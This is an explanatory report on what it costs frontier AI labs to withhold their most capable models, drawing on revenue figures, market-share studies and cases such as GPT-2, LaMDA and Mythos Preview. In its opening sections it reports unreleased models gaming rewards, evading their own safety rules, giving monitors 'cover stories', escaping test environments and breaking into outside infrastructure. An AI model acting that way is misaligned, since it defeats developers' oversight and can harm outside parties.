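# Whether frontier AI labs can afford to withhold their most capable models

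## What does it mean to withhold a model, and why is it debated now?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. A lab normally tests a new model for some months and then sells access to it. Withholding means not offering a finished model to the general public, whether the lab keeps it for its own staff or sells it only to selected customers. Mills (2026) described a dispute over this practice in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026. Mills reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the companies' most powerful models can safely go on sale.

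More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything the public can use, and that these models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Part of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns by trial and error, earning rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at gaming the rewards, sometimes by going around their own safety rules. Monitoring is also a problem. Researchers have long relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources say the newest internal models show less of this reasoning and sometimes produce a "cover story" instead.

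Some staff want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026), published in an Axios newsletter, describes a variant in which outsiders could buy products for business, science or mathematics, but only the lab would have wide access to the model. Others want the companies to stop training new models altogether, while some insiders think the problems are fixable. Employees also told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

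Mills's sources are anonymous and chose to speak, so the reporting does not establish how many of their colleagues agree. They describe an argument still in progress. Parekh (2026) noted a day later, in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, that both companies were selling flagship models at the time, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but neither estimated the cost. Anthropic's spokesperson added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

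The claims about the models have more outside support than the claims about staff opinion. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model, Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) listed containment failures that were public by August. During a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta had each reported models escaping closed test environments, and the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company's unreleased models showed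 "various degrees of misalignment". A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers intended.

The gap between internal and public models existed before 2026. AI Frontiers' commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) pointed out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. The situation changed in 2026 partly because of the incidents. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in started a broader shift in thinking at the labs. The companies were also preparing to list their shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (September 2026) described them as trying to persuade Wall Street that their sales would keep growing while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. Anthropic has since listed its shares.

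Staff opinion also carries unusual weight in this industry. Fried and Mills (2026) reported in *AI's rebellion phase* that a small group of highly paid researchers was challenging executives and shaping policy at OpenAI and other labs. The companies need these researchers to build the next model, so any deal on safety has to satisfy them too.

### How a lab spends and earns

A lab's characteristic expense is computing power, which it uses for training and inference. Training builds the model. The lab pays this large cost before the first sale, and the amount is the same whether the model has a hundred million users or none. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers, and its cost rises with every answer.

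Labs measure inference in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. They also use a lot of inference themselves. Parekh cites one research run at Anthropic, on an unreleased model, that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. At the highest current list price, that much output would cost roughly $1,250. The true cost of running an unreleased model is unknown, but internal deployment (a lab's use of its own model for its own work) always takes up machines that could have served customers.

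Labs earn money from their models in two main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, commonly $20 or $200. Businesses and software developers more often connect their own programs to the model through an interface called an API and pay by the token. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $40 per million output tokens for their top models. Drawing on figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Parekh estimates that a $200 subscriber who uses the full monthly allowance receives about $2,500 worth of output at API prices. Such a plan makes commercial sense only if most subscribers use far less than their allowance, and by Parekh's figures a typical subscriber uses about a fifth of it.

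Business use matters most for Anthropic. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* identifies the coding tool Claude Code as the biggest driver of growth. Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $2.5 billion in February, and together with enterprise customers it brings in more than half of the company's revenue. Morningstar's analyst also wants to know how much of their usage customers have committed to by contract. The answer is directly relevant to withholding a model, because customers who pay by the token and have no commitment can quickly move to a rival's better one.

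EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent that amount in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion. Compute and infrastructure therefore took about 55 cents of every dollar earned. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, up from $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year.

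To secure that much capacity, labs sign compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease it over several years. Anthropic's commitments run to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts roughly $800 billion in the company's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure from the same filing. If a contract is take-or-pay, the lab owes the money whether or not it uses the machines.

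A lab commits to much of its spending before it knows what its models will earn. If it then withholds one, it has already spent the training money and still owes the contract payments, so it must rely on sales of older or weaker models to cover both. But withholding also frees computing capacity that the lab can use for research, because a model without public users needs no public inference.

### Degrees of access

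Between publishing a model and never building it lie several intermediate positions, and they differ a good deal in what a lab gives up.

Open weights give the widest access. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall the model, and collects nothing when other people run it on their own machines.

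General release, the usual commercial arrangement, lets anyone subscribe or use the API, but the parameters stay on computers that the lab controls, so it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Releasing its best model this way still helps the lab's rivals to some extent, because they can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. US officials have alleged that Chinese developers did this with American models. If they are right, those developers built comparable systems at lower cost and then sold subsidised versions in Western markets, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

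A lab can also release a model with some abilities blocked. In September 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra broadly but at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Most customers lose little this way. But the approach suits dangers that a lab can separate from the rest of the model, as it more or less can with hacking. The employees who spoke to Mills worry about models that deceive their monitors, and a lab has no obvious way to block deception while selling the model's other abilities.

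Under gated access, a lab lets only selected outside organisations use the model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own code and in open-source software. A lab can still earn money from a gated model. Parekh gives the preview's price as $125 per million tokens, about three times the current top list price.

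A still narrower option is to sell products built on the model without giving customers access to the model itself. Allen compares this to how both companies first released their most cyber-capable models, but the comparison is loose because organisations in Anthropic's programme could put their own questions to Mythos Preview. Under a strict version of this option, a drug company might receive a list of candidate molecules without ever prompting the model. That would give the lab closer control and leave anyone trying to distil the model with much less material.

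Labs also keep some models for internal use only. Google's engineers have a coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data that outsiders cannot buy, according to AI Frontiers. More recently, Anthropic said it was using a model it calls Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, but "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic describes Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell, so it is a weak example of a lab giving up a product.

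At the far end of the scale, the lab trains no new model. This is the only position that saves the cost of training, but it leaves the lab with no new model to use in its own research. Withholding, as defined above, covers gated access, product-only sale and internal use. A release with blocked abilities counts as partial withholding.

A lab does not always decide when a model moves along this scale. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By then, Anthropic had revoked access to two of its frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a directive from the US Commerce Department.

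How long a lab withholds a model is a separate decision from who may use it. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the news that OpenAI was delaying Astra. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), so the public delay lasted less than four weeks. A delay like that postpones sales, while permanent withholding cancels them and leaves the lab to recover the cost of training some other way. A lab could also adopt a standing delay, keeping each new model to itself for, say, six months. It would still sell every model eventually, but with less of a lead over competitors.

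### Three senses of "afford"

Whether a lab can afford to withhold a model depends on what "afford" means, and people who disagree about it are often answering different questions. One meaning is solvency, which requires the lab to pay its staff, suppliers and computing contracts on time from sales and cash in hand. Another is access to new capital, which requires investors or lenders to keep supplying money on terms the lab can accept. They will look at expected sales more than at current cash. The last is competitive position, which requires the lab to still have leading models, customers and researchers after its rivals have released their models.

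Anthropic's position in the autumn of 2026 shows how a lab can be financially secure and still vulnerable to competition. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. It could have withheld a finished model for a while and still paid its bills. Yet its revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes this mainly to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors', while OpenAI's Astra was impressing users. A lab that deliberately sold a model weaker than its best would risk similarly disappointing growth, even if it remained solvent.

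The slippage could then spread to fundraising. Before the share sale, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* estimated that a reported target valuation of $2 trillion would be about 31 times the company's annualised revenue in July. Investors pay such a multiple because they expect growth, and Morningstar's analyst advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit earnings from the most capable models. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026), however, suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

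Competition also gives labs some reason to withhold models. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, a lab has a strong reason to keep it to itself, since selling it would give competitors the same help. Anthropic's plans offer some support for this argument. By Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, the company's core strategy is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at that.

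## Which models have labs held back, and what did it cost them?

Labs were holding back finished models years before the current dispute. These early cases provide little evidence of the cost, because each company either had nothing to sell yet or earned its money from something else.

### GPT-2, LaMDA and the olympiad model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two computer scientists from Brown University had built and published a model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

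OpenAI lost no sales to the delay, because it had no commercial product and did not open its API until June 2020. The delay also did not deter Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, from investing $1 billion in July 2019, halfway through the staged release.

Google had far more to protect. In May 2021 it presented LaMDA, a model built for conversation, but it kept the model almost entirely to its own staff until August 2022, when it opened a limited demonstration to small groups of outsiders. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told employees that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up. Chatbots make things up, and people expect Google's answers to be right. Google still announced Bard, a chatbot built on a light version of LaMDA, in February 2023. It opened Bard to the public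 in the United States and Britain in March, 22 months after it first showed LaMDA.

The delay barely shows in Google's accounts. Its search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $175 billion in 2023. But ChatGPT took the lead in a new market and by one estimate had 100 million users within two months. Google also lost two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who left in 2021, frustrated that Google would not release their chatbot, and founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the start-up's technology and brought both men back. That sum is probably the closest measure of what withholding LaMDA cost Google, though it paid for other things as well.

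In July 2025, OpenAI held back a model that it did not present as dangerous. It announced that the experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Altman said that OpenAI did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months. He described the experimental model as a research system whose techniques would go into later products. Google DeepMind announced its own gold-medal result two days later. It gave the model behind it to a small group of mathematicians and sold subscribers a faster, weaker version from August.

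OpenAI released GPT-5, a separate model, less than three weeks after the olympiad announcement. Customers therefore had a new model to buy, and nobody could have separated the sales OpenAI lost by withholding the mathematics model from the sales it gained on GPT-5. The episode shows that a lab can advertise an ability long before selling it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had more at stake in April 2026, because it made its money by selling access to models and was holding back its best one. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

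Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anyone who could find such flaws could also exploit them, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it intended to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less risky model.

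Anthropic paid for much of the early use. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $125 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Even if partners used all the credits and each dollar of credit cost Anthropic a full dollar, the credits would equal about 0.6 percent of its revenue for the first half of 2026. The actual cost was lower, since list prices normally include a margin.

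A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. Only vetted security professionals and organisations could use it. OpenAI gave up less than Anthropic did, because ordinary customers could already buy GPT-5.4 and were only barred from using it for sensitive security work.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Many ran or supplied power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the original group of roughly 50 had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Even the expanded group was a tiny market compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations that Anthropic, in the same post, estimated would probably need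 the most advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which limited how long restricting access could do any good.

Only a week later, on 9 June, Anthropic partly lifted the restriction by releasing Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions in Anthropic's early data. In Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the restrictions on hacking for vetted security organisations, and it planned similar access for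 selected biologists.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June, it called its own safeguards "robust enough". It had been working on them for months, so the earlier post probably understated how close they were to being ready. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the launch, the company moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

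Mythos Preview never went on general sale, but the public waited only nine weeks for a cheaper model of comparable strength. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 percent below the preview's price. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June, and then to charge subscribers separately for it until the company had more computing capacity. But subscribers had it for only three days before it went offline.

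Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement. Its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the version current in November, describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, available only to vetted security teams and life scientists. Its output price starts at $40 per million tokens, the same as Fable 5.2's. In October, Anthropic replaced the original Glasswing membership with a verification programme with three levels of access. Anthropic therefore now withholds a set of abilities within a model that anyone can buy, and it no longer charges extra for them.

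### The government's delays in the summer of 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

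The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

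On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. The group numbered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

Fable 5 came back on worse terms, with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July and had to pay extra after that. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work beside its evaluators, and a "significant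 compute allocation" for testing and research. These continuing burdens would not show up in a count of lost sales.

Nobody has published a figure for the sales Anthropic lost. The most direct evidence is an August Financial Times article, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026), which reports that revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's action, and has since rebounded. Annualised revenue was $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* objects that two revenue figures more than two months apart cannot isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. The newsletter adds that three days of access is too short a time for customers to come to depend on a product.

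The suspension removed roughly $200 million to $270 million of Fable sales, if Fable 5 would have accounted for 8 to 11 percent of spending on Anthropic's models in June. At May's rate, Anthropic took in about $2.4 billion every 19 days. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026), a blog post named after Hammond's article, gives July figures from Ramp, a payments company that tracks software spending by 70,000 businesses. Fable accounted for 8.0 percent of those businesses' spending on Anthropic's models, against 28.0 percent for Opus 4.8. Hammond reports that Fable's share had levelled off at about 11 percent by late August. Anthropic's total loss was presumably smaller, since some customers will have used Opus instead, but the estimate leaves out anyone who moved to a competitor and stayed there.

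Weak evidence suggests that customers did move. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned blog post, tracked use of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between different companies' models. Anthropic's share of the text that developers sent to models there fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6 percent in the last full week of June. The post attributes the loss mainly to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

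But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, during the suspension, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and it would surely have taken some customers anyway. The comparison also starts from a launch-week peak. In the week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic handled roughly 4.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, which was 19.1 percent of a smaller total. In the last week of June it handled 5.6 trillion, even though it was losing share.

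On 18 June, with the models still offline, FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central estimate of Anthropic's annualised revenue for May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, because Claude Code ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which the order did not touch. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, but it does explain why the company could withstand the order. Anthropic had lost its best model but kept nearly everything that customers were paying for. However, its share prospectus warned that government actions could cause revenue losses and disrupt the business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

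Two weeks after Anthropic held back a model, OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) adds that OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

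The legal basis differed from Anthropic's case. According to Fortune (2026), an executive order from earlier that month set up a voluntary arrangement under which labs could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also called its own limits voluntary, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "keeps the best tools from users". After further tests by the Commerce Department, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) denied that the government had given permission, saying companies needed none. The broad release came 13 days after the preview began.

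The launch went well despite the delay. Hammond reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35 percent between the start of July and late August, to more than $40 billion, and that GPT-5.6 boosted the company after a slow start to the year. The top version cost $30 per million output tokens, well below Fable 5's $50. If GPT-5.6 was responsible for the whole increase, and the increase would otherwise have come 13 days sooner, the delay cost OpenAI around $370 million. That estimate is probably too high, since other things surely drove sales too. Even so, a short delay to a model that many customers want may cost more than a longer suspension of one that most find too expensive. Investors worried more about the precedent than the lost days, and one venture capitalist told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

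### Did holding Mythos back cost Anthropic anything?

Anthropic grew so quickly in the spring of 2026 that withholding its best model appears to have cost it almost nothing. Its run-rate revenue was $14 billion at its February funding round, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse, and $47 billion by late May. It kept that model from nearly all of its customers for the last seven weeks of that period.

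The timing weakens the inference. The investment firm InterCapital puts the run-rate at $30 billion early in the second quarter, which began on 1 April. About half of the rise had therefore happened by around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and that part of the rise is not evidence about the effect of restricting the model.

The other half came from products that Anthropic was selling without restriction. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* attributes the growth mainly to adoption by large businesses and to Claude Code. Those products were also improving. Anthropic's next-best model was Opus 4.6 when Glasswing began, and by the start of June the public could buy Opus 4.8. Customers who wanted a stronger model had few alternatives, because no competitor was yet selling one in the Mythos class and OpenAI was having a slow spring. Demand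 for AI coding tools was rising fast enough to hide a considerable loss from withholding Mythos.

The S-1 figures discussed earlier show that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, even though Fable 5 was on sale for almost all of the quarter. Selling its best model is unlikely to have slowed the company down. Fable 5's high price, competition from GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's larger size are more plausible causes. Timing alone is also weak evidence of how the restriction affected the spring figures.

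Measuring the cost would require knowing what Anthropic would have earned if it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone from April, with the same rivals and the same computing capacity. That capacity was short. If every available chip was already serving paying customers, selling Mythos would have meant selling less of something else, and the loss would be only the difference in profit.

The launch of Fable 5 could have served as a test, since it put a model of the same class on general sale, but the government ended sales after three days. Comparing Glasswing members with similar companies outside the programme would not answer the question either. Anthropic chose the members for their importance to the world's software and gave them free credits, so their spending would differ anyway.

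Comparing organisations within the programme may work better. The 150 or so that Anthropic invited in June had to pass a security check before they could start, and presumably they did not all pass at once. If the order depended mostly on paperwork, Anthropic could compare what early and late entrants spent during the weeks when only the early ones had access. It would have to count their total spending on AI, including payments to rivals, because a customer who switches from Opus to Mythos adds little to the total. The invited organisations were still unusual customers, but the comparison would at least separate the model's effect from that of the wider boom.

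Until someone does this, Fable 5's later sales are the best guide. If Anthropic had sold a model of this class for the nine weeks between 7 April and 9 June, and the model had taken the same 8 to 11 percent of spending, it would have brought in between $500 million and $750 million. This assumes that the company's annualised revenue averaged about $38 billion over that time. The sales would have equalled 3 to 5 percent of its revenue for the first half of the year. Some of them would have replaced Opus sales, so the net loss was probably lower.

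Multiplying this estimate would not give the cost of a longer restriction, because Anthropic held Mythos back for nine weeks in which nobody else was selling an equivalent. Anthropic forecast that competitors would catch up in 6 to 12 months. Once they did, customers who could not buy the model from Anthropic could buy a similar one elsewhere, and might move the rest of their business there too.

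## How much revenue depends on selling the newest model?

The cost of withholding a model for longer than Anthropic withheld Mythos depends on how long the lab's lead lasts and how readily its customers switch to competitors.

### How quickly customers move

On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, buyers can switch from one company's model to another's by changing a single string of text. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used archived copies of the marketplace's public rankings to reconstruct weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026. They measured each model's share of revenue four weeks after it first appeared, when developers had had time to try it, and tracked it for a year. The typical frontier model lost half of that share in the next twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty weeks. After a year, it had about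 4 percent of its four-week share left.

Customers left the older models because better ones had come out. The older models had not deteriorated, and their prices had barely changed. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and about a third, depending on how closely one company's models substitute for each other. Withholding its next model would therefore protect a lab's current model from only a small part of the competition. If rivals kept releasing at the same pace, the current model's share would halve in perhaps 13 to 18 weeks instead of 12.

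Zhang and colleagues explain the speed with a model of demand in which each buyer weighs capability against price. A product that stays the same loses share at a continuous yearly rate of θ × (1 − s) × g, where θ is the sensitivity of demand to capability, s is the product's current market share, and g is the yearly growth in the capability of the alternatives. They estimate θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability, based on the spread of test results among the models on sale. An advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share by about 15. The alternatives improve by roughly one standard deviation a year, so a model with a small share should lose half of it in about three months, which is close to what happened.

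A frontier model's share of use halved in nine weeks for programming, 22 weeks for legal work, and about seven months for role-play, but did not fall at all for translation. The fast decline in programming is a problem for Anthropic because so much of its revenue comes from coding.

New models also win customers quickly. A new frontier model typically entered an application's ten most-used models within about a week, and its share there peaked after about four weeks. The shift takes longer across the whole marketplace because buyers must test a model on their own work before switching. About a third of a rival's eventual effect on an older model occurs within three weeks, and two thirds within about two months. A lab that delays a release by two weeks will therefore keep most of its customers, but it may not if it delays by three months.

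OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be able to switch models, while large companies with negotiated contracts buy elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues expect those companies to move more slowly because they have built and tested systems around one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that even on OpenRouter, only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more models in the latest month of its data. The others used one, so when they switch, all of their spending moves at once. Of Anthropic's new accounts on the marketplace, 12.8 percent were still active in the twelfth week, twice the rate for Meta's. Many of the rest were probably people trying a model out.

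Anthropic's contracts would do little to keep its larger customers from leaving. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Much of that revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly two months of sales at the third quarter's pace. It has been offering discounts for multi-year deals with fixed minimum payments. But corporate IT teams were avoiding long commitments in April so they could switch suppliers, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, and several Wall Street banks were focusing on giving staff a choice of models.

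A model can lose market share without losing revenue if the market is growing fast enough. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, and the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned almost as much as it had at the start. The largest developers' total sales grew more slowly. If the marketplace had grown only as fast as their sales, the same model's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent. In a boom, a lab can therefore go some months without releasing a newer model before its revenue suffers.

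### How long a lead lasts

A frontier model keeps first place for about 41 days, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows the industry. Release dates roughly support this figure. Records from the research group Epoch AI show that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released six of their strongest models between 5 February and 23 April 2026, with no more than six weeks between consecutive releases. The first five scored within 1.5 points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. That difference is well inside the margin of error. A customer unhappy with any of these models could find a close substitute almost immediately.

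Open-weight models match the scores of proprietary models some months later. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's index gave an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

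These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. The lag is also longer for hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

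If a lab stopped improving what it sells, its closed rivals would probably pass it within weeks, and anyone could download a comparable model within three to ten months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 60 percent as much.

### What a delay costs

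A simple formula brings these quantities together:

**Cost of delay = (months of delay × extra monthly gross profit) + later profit from customers who leave**

A lab that delays a new model loses the extra gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service) that the model would have added during the delay. This is less than the model's total gross profit, because some of its sales would have replaced sales of the lab's older models. The lab also loses later profit from customers who switch to a rival during the delay and stay there after the model goes on sale.

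Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so if a new model would add ten percentage points to quarterly growth, delaying it for three months would remove about $1.2 billion from the next quarter's revenue. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of the year, which leaves a gross margin of about 85 percent. The margin on a new top model would probably be lower, since it costs more to run. Zhang and colleagues use 60 percent in an example of their own. At margins between 60 and 85 percent, the delay itself would cost Anthropic between $0.7 billion and $1.0 billion of gross profit.

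A lab can easily lose more than that if customers stay with rivals after the model is released. The table holds the delay at three months and varies the share of the lost business that rivals keep for a year after the release.

| Lost business that stays away for a further year | Total revenue lost | Gross profit lost at a 60% margin | Gross profit lost at an 85% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
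| Half | $3.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| All | $5.8 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.9 billion |

The ten points are an assumption, and so is the premise that the departed customers' spending would have stayed flat for the year. It would more likely have grown. The company is also bigger now, with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Ten points of that is $1.7 billion, which would raise every figure in the table by nearly half. The lab's fixed payments for computing would not fall to offset the lost revenue.

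Delaying a release costs a lab less in some circumstances, such as a shortage of computing capacity like the one in the spring. The size of the improvement also matters. Each release costs money for testing, safety work and setting up servers, so in the demand model of Zhang and colleagues a lab does best to wait until its next model is clearly better than the one on sale. Delaying a small improvement may therefore cost nothing. But market share rises so steeply with capability that a model twice as far ahead can win much more than twice the extra business, and labs are most likely to want to withhold the models that are furthest ahead.

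### Did falling behind slow Anthropic and OpenAI?

No lab has withheld its best model for long while rivals were selling one just as capable. The closest evidence comes from periods when a lab was selling its best model but many customers preferred a rival's.

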